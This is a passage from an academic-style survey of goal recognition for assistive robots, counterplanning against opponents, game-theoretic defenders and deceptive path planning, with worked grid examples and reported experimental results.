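Freedman and colleagues demonstrated their block-stacking program at a conference in 2019, where about fifteen people played or watched over an hour. This was not an experiment, but it revealed problems with when the program started helping. If it started immediately, it sometimes worked towards the wrong letters, and its moves made no sense to the players. They found its help less useful if it gave them a long head start.

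Wrong guesses could also lead to more wrong guesses because the program counted its own moves as evidence about the player's goal, a problem CLIPS avoids. In a few games, the program picked up a block the player needed, failed to find a plan, and then passed its turns while holding the block.

Even the program's sensible moves could confuse the player, because it planned moves for the player without telling them. One player who read the program's internal data said that seeing these expected moves would have explained its behaviour. In *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, Freedman and Zilberstein acknowledge that some interactive systems, including their own from 2017, impose the helper's knowledge on the person the helper observes.

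A recogniser trained on recordings of the person could reduce early mistakes. Elhadad and colleagues tested GRAIL, which learns from such recordings, on simulated actors that made pointless turns on their way to one of six goals. After a tenth of the route, GRAIL's three versions scored 0.42 to 0.47 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, while a method that had learned optimal behaviour scored 0.31. GRAIL needed only seven recordings per goal, which a household robot could collect within weeks. But recordings of someone working alone may not show how they behave with a helper, and Elhadad and colleagues did not test assistance.

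### People who change their goals or adapt to the helper

A person may change their mind after the helper has correctly recognised their goal. On the grid, someone heading for D might decide at (7,6) to go to R instead. The cost-difference formula doesn't favour R until their third step to the left. If they changed their mind at (10,6), it would take six steps. Until then, the helper would still be assisting with the old goal.

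The block-stacking program replans when the player makes an unexpected move, but it still counts all earlier moves as evidence. Freedman and colleagues leave open which observations a long-running helper should discard. Ghose and colleagues kept the person's goal fixed in their tests and list changing goals as future work, so their results don't show how quickly BALI would recover after a goal change.

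People also adapt to the helper. Some players at the demonstration treated the game as a puzzle and chose moves from which the recogniser could infer their goals. This turns keyhole recognition into intended recognition and should make the guesses more accurate, but the person then does extra work to help the system. Freedman and colleagues ask whether this defeats the purpose of providing help.

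A helper that has learned to work with one kind of partner may fail with another. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had five graduate students each build a structure with a robot arm. The student and the robot each knew only how the structure should look from their own side. One version of the robot used reinforcement learning and had practised with another learning program. In simulation, two such programs completed the task every time, in five steps. Only one of the five students finished the task with this robot, and the others gave up in frustration after eight to fourteen steps.

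All five students finished with two other versions, which used language models to plan and could hold a conversation. The version that also inferred the student's goal needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 for the one that didn't. Trust scores averaged 84.9 with goal inference and 81.1 without it, compared with 57.1 for the reinforcement-learning version and 68.6 before the experiment. With only five participants, the small difference between the language-model versions is weak evidence that inferring the goal helped. The failure of the reinforcement-learning version is much clearer, although that version was also at a disadvantage because it didn't take conversation into account.

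### Requests that mislead the helper

A request can mislead the helper even when the person is honest. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024) gives the example of someone who misunderstands how a robot works and asks it to water the plants in a greenhouse. The robot uses a hose, because that is its optimal plan, and causes a fire. The proposed remedy is to remove the hose beforehand.

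A person might also misstate their goal deliberately. CLIPS would be easy to deceive because it treats every request as an honest summary of a plan. In the gem example, someone who wanted the blue gem could make the same request, and CLIPS would infer that yellow was the most likely goal, with a probability of 0.64. Their actions would expose the lie only if they had to do something that didn't fit it. If they stood still and asked, the assistant would have no evidence except the false request.

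A person usually has little reason to lie to an assistant whose only aim is to help them. They may have a reason if the assistant keeps misunderstanding them, refuses to help with certain goals, or has to divide its time between several people. The experiments with CLIPS, BALI and the robot arm did not create such a conflict. Freedman and colleagues note that some players whose games failed may have meant to confuse the program, but a demonstration could not establish whether they had.

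## Blocking an opponent whose goal must be inferred

*Counterplanning* is planning to stop another agent from reaching its goal. The observer is then a *blocker* and the actor is its *opponent*. If the blocker guesses the wrong goal, the opponent may reach the real one, whereas a helper that guesses wrong wastes some of the person's time. The blocker can become surer of the goal by watching longer, but this leaves less of the opponent's plan to obstruct.

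Earlier counterplanning systems relied on rules or stored plans written for one domain, such as air combat. *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that needs only a classical planning problem for each side.

### Taking away something the opponent needs

If the blocker makes one of a goal's landmarks false for good, no plan for that goal can succeed, so the blocker doesn't need to know which plan the opponent is following. The method has four steps:

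1. It calculates the probability of each candidate goal with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method and keeps the most probable goal, or several if they tie.
2. It lists the landmarks that the opponent still has to achieve for all of the goals it kept.
3. It discards any landmark that the blocker has no action to make false. For each of the others, a planner calculates what it would cost the blocker to make the landmark false and what it would cost the opponent to achieve it. The landmark stays on the list only if the blocker's cost is no higher.
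4. It picks the remaining landmark that the opponent would reach first, and plans to make it false.

In one example, a terrorist is fleeing a city by plane, train or bus, and the police can set up one roadblock. When a camera shows her at a junction, they infer that she is heading for the airport. She must pass two more junctions to get there. The police could close either junction or the airport in time, and they choose the next junction because it stops her soonest.

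If two goals are equally likely and share a landmark, the blocker can act without knowing which one the opponent is pursuing. The block-stacking program used the same idea to help a player when it was still uncertain of the player's word.

### When the police arrive too late

In *Goal Reasoning for Autonomous Agents Using Automated Planning*, Pozanco (2020) adds costs to the case of the terrorist who must call from an untapped phone booth. The police can tap all the booths from their station. At the start, all three exits are equally likely, and the untapped booths are the only shared landmark that the police can remove. The terrorist could reach a booth in two steps and make the call in the third. The patrol also needs two steps to reach the station and a third to tap the booths, so it can't be sure of tapping them before she calls.

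A cautious version of the method does nothing at this point, because it accepts only plans that work whatever route the opponent takes. A more permissive version sends the patrol anyway, and succeeds if she is leaving by train or bus and uses one of the booths further north.

The 2018 rule would have excluded the booths even if the patrol had been standing in the station. The booths are untapped from the start, so the opponent's cost of achieving this landmark is zero, and the blocker's cost can't be that low. Later versions instead compare the blocker's cost with the last step at which the opponent still needs the landmark.

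In another example, the terrorist starts at (1,1), the bottom-left corner of a five-by-five map with a river. The airport is at (5,1), and the bus and train stations are in the two top corners. She moves up to (1,2), which is on an efficient route to either station but not to the airport. Every remaining route to either station passes through (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4). The police can't close (3,2) in time, but they can close either of the other two. They choose (3,3) if they want to stop her early, or (3,4) if they want to travel as little as possible.

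### How often the method stopped the opponent

The 2018 tests used ten problems of each type. The opponent carried out part of its plan, and then the blocker had to infer the goal and act. In Logistics, the blocker could disable a truck or plane. On road maps it could set up a roadblock, and on a computer network it could encrypt data or change a password. In Blocks, it could paint a block so that the opponent couldn't pick it up. On a grid with locked doors, it could steal a key or change a lock. The table shows the results out of ten with an optimal planner.

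| Problems | Right goal ranked first after 10% of the plan | After 70% | Opponent stopped after 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistics | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Roads, 20 junctions | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Roads, 50 junctions | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Computer network | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Blocks | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
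| Locked doors | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In Blocks, after watching a tenth of the opponent's plan, the blocker ranked the right goal first in only two problems but stopped the opponent in four. In the two where it ranked a wrong goal first, that goal shared a landmark with the right one. In Logistics, watching 70% of the plan instead of 50% raised the number of correct guesses from seven to nine, but the number of opponents stopped fell from eight to six.

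The blocker did worst on the grid with locked doors, the only domain where it had to travel, and took 4.5 actions on average there. In the other domains, a single action was enough wherever the opponent was, so those results are probably a poor guide to how a real patrol car would do. The tests also excluded computing time, although goal recognition with the optimal planner took 14 to 18 minutes per problem in Blocks.

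Pozanco later made the tests harder by giving the blocker more to do. To paint a block, for example, it first had to fetch the paint from another room. When the opponent had completed a tenth of its plan, the cautious version tried to stop it in one of ten such problems, and succeeded. The permissive version tried in all ten and succeeded in four. In Logistics, the cautious version never found a plan, because the opponent could always drive a truck away in one step.

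### Blocking in StarCraft

Also in 2018, Pozanco, Blanco and colleagues, in *Counterplanning in Real-Time Strategy Games through Goal Recognition*, adapted the method to StarCraft, a war game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight at the same time. Because the opponent keeps acting while the planner runs, they added the computing time to the blocker's cost and used a faster recogniser. After each action, the recogniser estimates how much closer the opponent has come to each goal and picks the goal with the largest decrease in distance.

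They tested it in five small games with one unit on each side.

| Game | Share of the opponent's plan observed before the blocker inferred the goal | Opponent stopped after | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take a gem | 2.2% | 80% of its plan | 4.8 seconds |
| Gather minerals or attack | 1.4% | 20% | 3.4 seconds |
| Gather minerals in a maze | 79.5% | Not stopped | |
| Build a base | 1.9% | 60% | 24.4 seconds |
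| Train a soldier | 2.6% | 50% | 4.3 seconds |

In the second game, the map was shaped like a Y, so the blocker could guard the fork without knowing which of three goals the opponent had. In the last game, the blocker destroyed the barracks, which the opponent needed for either type of soldier. The maze had two routes to every place, so the possible goals had no useful landmark in common, and by the time the blocker knew the goal, the blocker was too far away to stop the opponent.

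These results show that the method can run fast enough for a game, but not how often it would win. Pozanco and colleagues say they designed the games so the blocker could usually succeed. They also turned off the feature that hides most of the map from each player, and their opponent never changed its plan.

### Moving before the goal is known

In the maze, the blocker stood still while the opponent moved. In 2022, Pozanco and colleagues changed the method so that the blocker starts moving at once. The blocker looks for a landmark that it can remove for all the most probable goals. Until it finds one, it lists the landmarks it could still remove for each goal separately, takes one step towards their centroid, observes the opponent's next action and repeats the calculation.

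Suppose the terrorist is at (1,1) on the five-by-five map and the police car is at (5,2). The police could close any of the three stations or three middle cells in time. Each station blocks one exit and each middle cell blocks two, so the list has nine entries. A location's weight is its share of these entries, which is 1/9 for a station and 2/9 for a middle cell. A step west to (4,2) brings the car closer to the middle cells, which have a total weight of 6/9, but takes it further from the airport, which has a weight of 1/9.

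| Police car's first move | Terrorist's first move | Terrorist's distance to (3,2) | Police car's distance to (3,2) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waits at (5,2) | (1,1) to (1,2) | 2 | 2 | Too late |
| Moves to (4,2) | (1,1) to (1,2) | 2 | 1 | In time |

After the terrorist's first move, only the bus and the train remain likely goals, so the police can block her from both by closing (3,2). If they waited for that move before setting off, they would be too late to stop her.

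Pozanco and colleagues compared this method with the one that waits, using 100 random problems in each of four domains. In one of the two new domains, a Martian can steal a Mars rover's samples, and in the other, two companies compete to hire the same graduates. They also tested a blocker that moved at random until it found a plan, and one that headed for a randomly chosen blocking point.

| Domain | Stopped: waits | Stopped: moves at random | Stopped: heads for a random blocking point | Stopped: heads for the centroid | Actions taken: waits | Actions taken: heads for the centroid |
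| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Painted blocks | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Mars rover | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Hiring | 70% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Heading for the centroid helped most where the blocker had to travel. The Martian could reach any place in one action, so it gained little from an early start. Moving at random raised the success rate only in the painted blocks domain, so movement alone doesn't explain the improvement.

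Computing time rose by 5% to 18%. In the police domain the blocker also took three times as many actions, but this overstates the extra effort because the averages include only successful blocks, and the problems the waiting blocker couldn't solve tended to be those where it had further to go.

An early move can also be a mistake. If the terrorist had been heading for the airport, the police car at (5,2) could have moved one cell south. Pozanco constructed a case in which one step towards the centroid left the police car unable to return to the airport in time. Heading for a minimum covering state instead would have kept the car where it was. On random problems, targeting the centroid and targeting a minimum covering state gave almost the same results.

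### How a feint defeats the blocker

The opponents in the 2022 tests followed optimal plans for their real goals. Pozanco and colleagues leave deceptive opponents to future work, and no published experiment appears to have tested either method against one.

If we ignore the phone call, a terrorist who wants to reach the airport on the five-by-five map could get past the police with a single false step. She moves up to (1,2) while the police car moves to (4,2). The recogniser now rates the bus and the train as more likely goals, so the method rules out the airport and sends the car to (3,2). Meanwhile she steps back to (1,1), which adds two steps to her route but lets her walk to the airport. The police could have closed it with their first move.

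The police could still recover if they reconsidered all three exits. From (3,2), the police car is three moves from the airport, while the terrorist needs at least four. But the method stops inferring goals once it has a plan. Even if it inferred them again, it would rate all three exits equally likely, because the terrorist is back where she began.

The cautious version is no safer. Pozanco proves that its plans stop the opponent whatever route the opponent takes, but only for the goals that the recogniser has kept. The proof assumes that the opponent behaves optimally until the blocker moves, which keeps the real goal among them, but a single wasted step breaks this assumption.

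Part of the problem is that the method acts on the most probable goal, however small its lead. On the larger grid from earlier, suppose a guard at (5,10) can block R or D by getting there first. An actor whose goal is R takes one step right from (5,0), which raises the probability of D to 0.88. The guard goes to D and stays there, and the actor reaches R after 17 steps instead of 15. The guard could have waited, because it was five steps from D and the actor was still 14 steps away.

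A more patient guard would wait until the actor was six steps from one of the goals. This would defeat the single false step, a form of simulation that works against an eager guard, but the actor could then dissimulate by walking straight up the middle. At (5,9), the actor is six steps from both R and D, so the guard has to choose without knowing which is the real goal.

### Deceiving an observer that intervenes

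Two other lines of research have measured deception against an observer that acts. In Lewis and Miller's race, the pursuer caught honest agents more often than deceptive ones. In work by Suttle and colleagues, the observer places an obstacle that lengthens the actor's route but never makes the goal unreachable. This observer doesn't use landmarks.

They give the actor two ways to value a location. The first is the cost that the observer, given its beliefs, expects its best obstacle to add. The second is the cost that this obstacle would actually add for the actor. Suppose the observer can close one of two gates. Closing R's gate adds six steps to the route to R and none to the route to D, and closing D's gate does the reverse. If the observer gives R probability p, it expects to add 6p steps by closing R's gate and 6(1 − p) by closing D's.

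An actor that minimises the first value tries to keep p at 0.5, where the observer expects to add only three steps. An actor that minimises the second only needs p to be below 0.5, because the observer then closes the wrong gate and adds nothing. For this actor, a probability of 0.49 is as good as 0.02, so it gains nothing from a long visit to the decoy.

In one of their two test maps, the actor feints right, which draws the obstacle there and leaves the actor's shortest route open. In the other, the actor ignores candidate goals whose routes the observer can't obstruct. Routes designed for a passive observer make needless detours towards those goals.

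The benefit of the new routes was clearest when the observer acted between steps 1 and 5 on the first map or between steps 19 and 30 on the second. In these periods, the actor's position strongly affected the observer's beliefs, and an obstacle strongly affected the actor's cost. But after step 26 on the second map, one kind of route designed for a passive observer, which kept the goals equally likely, did better. On the first map, the routes designed for a passive observer did better outside steps 1 to 5, probably because most of them were shortest paths.

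The tests covered only these two small maps, and the observer intervened once, relying on the cost-based formula. Cao and colleagues' 2026 observer learns from repeated deception but does not intervene. Neither observer plans a response that accounts for possible feints, whereas a defender using an equilibrium strategy from game theory would.

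## When the observer expects to be deceived

A guard that expects a feint can still be deceived if it simply assumes the opposite of what the actor seems to be doing. On the grid, a step right from (5,0) makes a naive guard favour D. If the guard treated that step as a sign of R instead, an actor bound for D could step right, walk straight to D and find nobody there. The guard's best interpretation and the actor's best strategy therefore depend on each other.

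Game theory handles this by working out both sides' choices together. In 2006, Sviatoslav Braynov described adversarial planning and plan recognition as a single game. *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco, 2025) studies a defender that watches an attacker approach one of several targets. The defender must decide when to stop watching and protect one of them.

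### Deciding when to commit

The defender might be a commander whose troops need time to get from their base to a target. Once they have set off, the commander can't send them elsewhere. Like a blocker in counterplanning, the commander can wait to become surer of the target, but then has less time to act.

The attacker moves through a network of places joined by links of known length. It is assigned a target at random. Both sides know the probability of each target, but only the attacker learns which one was assigned. Both sides also know the *candidate walks*, the routes the attacker might take to each target.

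An attacker's strategy must include one walk for each target, even those the attacker turns out not to want, because the start of a walk hides the target only if the attacker might have started the same way towards another one.

A defender's strategy specifies when to commit and which target to protect. A *prefix* is the beginning of a walk, the part the defender has seen so far. A *prefix cut* is a set of prefixes that contains exactly one prefix of every candidate walk. The defender commits when the attacker completes a prefix in the cut, so it commits exactly once on each walk. A map assigns a target to each prefix in the cut.

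If the defender picks the right target while the attacker still has a distance x to go, its reward is q(x), the probability that it can protect the target in time. If it picks the wrong target, its reward is 0. A strategy's expected reward is the average over all targets, weighted by how likely each one is. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the attacker loses whatever the defender gains.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

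Bernardini and colleagues give an example with two equally likely targets. Each target has a short walk of 3 units, which reveals the target after the first unit, and a long walk of 4 units. The two long walks share their first 2 units, up to a junction. The protection probability is q(x) = x/4.

If the defender commits at the start, it has to guess and is right half the time. Its expected reward is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 if the attacker takes a short walk, and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 if it takes a long one. If the defender waits, it can identify the target of a short walk with 2 units left, for a reward of 1/2. On a long walk, its expected reward is 1/4 whether it guesses at the junction (1/2 × 1/2) or waits until the attacker has chosen a branch and has 1 unit left.

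| Defender | Attacker takes a short walk | Attacker takes a long walk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commits at the start | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Waits | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If the attacker always takes the short walk, the defender should wait. But if the attacker knows that the defender will wait, it should take the long walk. If the defender knows that the attacker knows this, it should commit at the start, which makes the short walk better for the attacker again. This reasoning can repeat forever, and a player who stops at any step loses to one who thinks a step further.

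The solution is for both sides to choose at random, with the right probabilities. If the attacker takes the short walk with probability p, the defender's expected reward is 3p/8 + (1 − p)/2 from committing at the start and p/2 + (1 − p)/4 from waiting. These are equal when p = 2/3. By the same reasoning, the defender should commit at the start two-thirds of the time. The defender's expected reward is then 5/12, and neither side can improve its result by changing its strategy alone.

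A pair of strategies with this property is a *Nash equilibrium*. It ends the regress because each side can know the other's probabilities and still have no better reply. Only the outcome of each random choice has to stay secret. The equilibrium also guarantees the defender more than either fixed rule does, since an attacker can hold the defender to 1/4 if it always waits and to 3/8 if it always commits at the start.

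The result depends on q. Suppose protection is certain whenever the attacker is at least 3 units away, so that q(x) is x/3 up to a maximum of 1. Committing at the start now gives 1/2 against either walk, while waiting gives 2/3 against the short walk and 1/3 against the long one. In equilibrium, the attacker takes the long walk at least half the time and the defender always commits at the start. The best defender in this version therefore does no goal recognition, because the attacker can make its movements so ambiguous that waiting to observe them doesn't help.

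### Approximating the equilibrium on larger maps

A real map has far too many prefix cuts to list in a table, so Bernardini and colleagues use *fictitious play*, in which a program plays the game against itself for many rounds. In every round, each side chooses the best reply to the mixture of strategies the other has used so far.

In the two-target example, suppose the attacker takes the short walk in the first round and the defender commits at the start. In the second round, the attacker takes the short walk again, but the defender waits, because that is the best reply to a short walk. The attacker has now seen one early commitment and one late one. If the defender kept mixing the two equally, it would average 7/16 against the short walk and 3/8 against the long one, so the attacker switches to the long walk. The choices keep changing, but their proportions approach two-thirds and one-third.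 Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in every zero-sum game of this kind.

The program never has to list all the strategies, because it only needs best replies. The attacker can consider each target separately and pick the walk on which the defender would earn least. The defender solves an *optimal stopping* problem, working backwards from the ends of the walks:

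value of a prefix = the larger of (reward for committing now, average value of the next prefixes).

It commits at the earliest prefix where continuing to watch would be no better.

Bernardini and colleagues tested this on a 30-by-30 grid and a 256-by-256 map of part of Shanghai, with two to five randomly placed targets. They ran 200 problems for each map and number of targets, using up to 1,000 candidate walks per target. Fictitious play ran for 10,000 rounds on the grid and 1,000 on the city map. They compared the result with two simpler defenders. One commits to the furthest target at the start. The other waits until the attacker has halved its initial distance to a target, then protects that target.

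The fictitious-play defender outperformed both simpler rules, and its advantage grew with the number of targets. An equilibrium strategy must do at least as well as any other against an equilibrium attacker, so the comparison mainly measures how much worse the simpler rules do. It does not include a cost-based recogniser, which Bernardini and colleagues considered too different to compare directly.

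The way the program generated candidate walks may also have made the attacker less deceptive than it could have been. The program used an algorithm that finds the shortest routes first. On an open grid, a target ten cells across and ten cells up can be reached by 184,756 shortest routes, so all 1,000 candidates would be shortest routes and the attacker could never make a feint that lengthened its path.

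### Defenders that choose at every step

*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier model in which the defender chooses a target to protect at every step, rather than only once. The defender earns points each time the choice is right, so the attacker wants a route that is short and reveals little about the target.

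Ang and colleagues considered defenders whose choice depends only on the attacker's current position, which let them solve the game with a linear program. Like the cost-difference formula, such a defender ignores the path the attacker took. The defender's guaranteed score holds even against an attacker with a more complicated strategy, but they do not establish whether a defender that remembered the path could do better.

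In one example with two equally likely targets and 10 points for each correct choice, the defender's expected score was 30.0. The defender was then allowed to redesign the environment by placing a 10-point penalty on three links before the attacker set off. With the best choice of links, the score rose to 43.3. A faster method, which repeatedly penalises the link the attacker is most likely to use and solves the game again, reached 40.0. Unlike the airport barrier, this design accounts for an attacker that changes its route in response.

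Most deceptive planners rely on an assumed model of how the observer reasons. *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when neither side knows the other's reasoning in advance. The attacker privately knows which of two goals is real. The defender receives one unit of resources for each unit of distance the attacker travels and must permanently assign each unit to one of the goals. The attacker wants as few units as possible at its real goal when it arrives.

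When every step has length 1, the equilibrium defender assigns a step's unit to the likelier goal if that step brings the attacker closer to it than at any earlier point. Otherwise, the defender assigns the unit to the other goal. The table applies this rule to the grid, with a prior of 0.6 for R, and compares it with a defender that assigns each unit to whichever goal the cost-difference formula favours.

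| Attacker's route | Steps | Units at the real goal, cost-based defender | Units at the real goal, equilibrium defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To R: up the middle, then left | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| To R: one step right, up, then left | 17 | 6 | 15 |
| To D: up the middle, then right | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| To D: right, then up | 15 | 15 | 10 |

A single false step cuts the cost-based defender's protection of R from 15 units to 6, but has no effect on the equilibrium defender. In exchange, the equilibrium defender protects D less well against an attacker that goes there openly. An attacker bound for D can still hide its goal by going up the middle, so the attacker's best strategy on this grid is to keep its goal ambiguous without feinting.

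Obstacles can complicate the equilibrium. On a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and the same prior, the attacker with the likelier goal chose at random between two routes, taking the more deceptive one two-thirds of the time. Against this attacker, when the likelier goal was real, the cost-based defender averaged 8.33 units there and the equilibrium defender 15. When the less likely goal was real, the cost-based defender did better, with 15 units to 6. Overall, the cost-based defender averaged 11 units and the equilibrium defender 11.4. An attacker that knew it faced a cost-based defender might have widened this gap by planning its route accordingly.

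A defender with a secret can also gain from deception. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), the defender knows which of two assets is the decoy, but the attacker doesn't. In one example, the defender assigns resources to the decoy with probability 0.29. This leaves the attacker's belief split 53 to 47 when the attacker must choose its direction, and the defender does better as a result. The paper contrasts this with "deception for the sake of deception", which improves a separate measure of deceptiveness but worsens the overall result.

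### Observers that intervene or learn

An actor that prepares for a perfect opponent may miss the chance to deceive a weaker one. Suttle and colleagues tested a cautious actor that treats the problem as a zero-sum game and assumes the observer will always choose the most damaging obstacle. It did no better than their deceptive planner when deception mattered most, although the planner's longest and most deceptive routes came close to the cautious actor's.

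The observer in those tests never came to expect deception, however often the actor misled it. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, the observer is a neural network that sees about half of each journey and estimates which of five goals the actor is heading for. It then receives the full route and the true goal, and learns from them. The actor also adjusts its strategy, using the observer's estimate.

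An actor that only reacts after each journey prepares for the observer it has just faced, but that observer has since learned something new. Cao and colleagues' planner, DeMP, also adjusts after every journey, but every two journeys it changes the strategy it adjusts from, to try to anticipate what the observer will learn next. Over 400 journeys, the observer gave the real goal a lower probability with DeMP than with fixed deceptive methods or an actor that only reacted. DeMP's routes were slightly longer.

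In another test, pirates pursued the actors towards whichever goal the observer considered most likely. The pirates caught every kind of actor more often as the observer gained experience, but they caught DeMP least often. It is unclear how much of DeMP's advantage came from anticipation, because the program used an approximation that leaves out some of the theory's terms. The actor was also told after each journey what the observer had believed, which a real enemy is unlikely to reveal.

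This contest resembles fictitious play, since each side keeps responding to the other's past actions, but nothing guarantees that it will reach an equilibrium. An actor that wants a guarantee can instead assume that the observer will eventually learn all its routes, and plan accordingly. Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2020), in *An Optimization Approach to Robust Goal Obfuscation*, plan the routes to all the destinations together. They measure how far the actor still has to go once its movements fit only planned routes to a single destination.

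On the grid, the set could consist of two routes that both go up the middle column, one then turning left to R and the other right to D. An observer that knows both routes still can't identify the goal until the actor takes its first step to the side, which leaves four steps to go. No other set of routes would reduce this distance, even with longer routes, because the limit depends on the distance between the two destinations closest to each other. The radius of maximum probability led to the same turning point, but for an observer that trusts the cost-difference formula.

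A destination far from all the others needs a different kind of protection. The planner sends the actor close to it first, even when the goal is one of two other destinations that are near each other. The observer can't tell whether the isolated destination is the goal until the actor either enters it or continues past. If the actor continues, the observer still doesn't know which of the other two is the goal.

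An example with four destinations shows why planning the routes together matters. A method by Keren and colleagues picks the most ambiguous route to each destination separately, so an observer who has learned these routes can identify one destination from the first step. A set of routes planned jointly at the same cost keeps that destination hidden for four steps, however much the observer learns. Computing joint routes takes less than four minutes on average on a 200-by-200 grid with 12 destinations.

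The guarantee concerns which destinations are possible, not how likely they are. An observer that knows the actor goes to R nine times out of ten can send a guard there while the actor is still in the middle column, and will usually be right.

### What equilibrium assumes about people

An equilibrium defender doesn't need its opponent to be rational. In the two-target example, it averages 5/12 whether the attacker always takes the short walk, always takes the long one or switches between them arbitrarily. But it gains nothing from the attacker's mistakes. If the attacker always took the short walk, a defender that noticed could wait every time and average 1/2.

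Using equilibrium to predict what people will do requires much stronger assumptions. Both players would have to understand the game, work out the right probabilities and choose without falling into a pattern. *Sequential Sampling Equilibrium* (2022) describes players who put time and effort into gathering evidence before choosing, and gives a rationale for Nash equilibrium as the time and effort required approach zero. Someone with a few seconds to choose between two roads may be far from meeting these conditions. Bernardini and colleagues, Ang and colleagues and Rostobaya and colleagues tested only simulated players, so their results don't show how people would play.

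Rostobaya and colleagues point out another simplification in their model. Only the attacker has a secret, and both sides see all the attacker's movements, so both can track the same belief about its goal. Neither has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs. If the defender also had a secret, such as its number of troops, the attacker would have to consider what the defender thought the attacker believed about that number.

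The guarantee also requires the defender to know the payoffs. Suppose the defender wrongly thinks that protection is certain from 3 units away, when the true probability is still x/4. It will always commit at the start, and an attacker that knows the true probability can hold it to 3/8 by taking the short walk. The attacker may also have aims that a zero-sum game leaves out, such as getting home safely, in which case it may not behave as predicted.

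Not knowing all the routes can hurt the defender more. Suppose the short walk to the first target has a hidden turning after one unit, and taking it leads to the second target in a total of 4 units. A defender that waits will see the attacker walk that first unit, so it will protect the first target and earn nothing. The equilibrium defender waits a third of the time, so its average reward against an attacker that uses the hidden route falls to 1/3, below the 5/12 that the equilibrium was supposed to guarantee.

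Adding routes makes the game harder to solve. Bernardini and colleagues used fictitious play and still limited the attacker to 1,000 walks per target, and Rostobaya and colleagues' method handles only two goals. These games cover only movement through a network, while cost-based recognition also works for tasks such as stacking blocks or delivering packages.

A defender could accept some of these losses and try to exploit its opponent's habits instead of guarding against every strategy. It would then need to know how that opponent actually deceives, which it can't learn from an equilibrium calculation.

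## Recognising the goal of a person who is deceiving

A defender that wants to exploit its opponent's habits first needs to observe people deceiving. Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, recorded both the moves and the gaze of people trying to hide their goals. Defences that use moves alone had recovered little of the accuracy lost to deception, and gaze was a possible second source of evidence.

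### Gaze as evidence of a goal

People usually look at a place before they act on it, so their gaze can indicate their goal before their actions do. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition*, using Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim railway routes to connect pairs of cities. Players keep their pairs secret because an opponent who guesses them can block the connection by claiming a route first.

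An eye tracker records *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. For each possible goal i, the program calculates

score(i) = log(λ × total fixation time + (1 − λ) × number of fixations),

where λ sets how much time counts relative to number. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives a probability for each goal. This replaces the prior in the usual calculation:

Pr(i | moves, gaze) ∝ Pr(i | gaze) × Pr(moves | i).

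In 20 games, the program repeatedly listed the ten routes, out of 79, that a player was most likely to claim. With gaze data, 71% of the listed routes were correct, compared with 47% without it. Gaze data improved the result in 16 games and worsened it in one.

The players in those games did not know that their opponent could see where they were looking. A player who does know can stare at a decoy, and the formula will then assign a higher probability to the decoy being the goal.

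### Discounting long looks

Le and colleagues took a clue from sport. In penalty shootouts, for example, players look longer at the side they don't intend to shoot at. An ordinary fixation lasts about 300 milliseconds, so the program treats much longer ones as suspicious. It gives each goal an *honesty degree*,

h(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × (t − 350))),

where t is the fixation time for that goal in milliseconds. The honesty degree is 0.92 at 300 milliseconds, 0.50 at 350 and 0.08 at 400. The program multiplies each goal's gaze probability by its honesty degree, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

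Suppose an actor on the grid is heading for R but looks mostly at D, so gaze alone gives R a probability of 0.3. If t is 300 for R and 400 for D, the discount raises R's probability to 0.84. The table combines these figures with the cost-difference formula.

| Actor's position | Probability of R from moves | Moves and gaze at face value | Moves and discounted gaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (5,6) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
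| (7,6) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Discounted gaze can settle a tie, but it can't outweigh a strong feint.

The meaning of t is not entirely clear. The 350-millisecond threshold comes from the average length of a single fixation, but the published formula adds up the lengths of all fixations on the goal. If the formula is taken literally, two ordinary fixations on a goal would reduce its honesty degree almost to zero.

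The program also allows for people who watch their real goal out of the corner of their eye. When a look is suspicious, the program counts part of it towards the other goals. Goals further from the gaze point get a larger share, up to an angle of 80 degrees, which is wider than a monitor at a normal viewing distance. This suits someone who stares at a decoy far from the real goal, but not someone who looks just to the side of the real goal.

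A separate measure is the distance between the person's gaze and the piece they are moving, with a threshold of 150 pixels, or about four centimetres. Le and colleagues used it to score how deceptive someone's gaze was over a whole game. It does not affect the goal probabilities.

### The navigation game

In the first study, 30 people from one university, aged 22 to 35, steered a vehicle across small grid maps with three to six possible destinations. Each person played ten maps in each of three rounds, for 900 games. In the first round they simply went to the goal. In the second, the researchers asked them to move as if deceiving an observer who did not know the goal. In the third, the researchers also told them that an eye tracker was recording their gaze and that a program would use it to infer their intentions. The observer was imaginary, and the paper mentions no reward for deceiving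 well.

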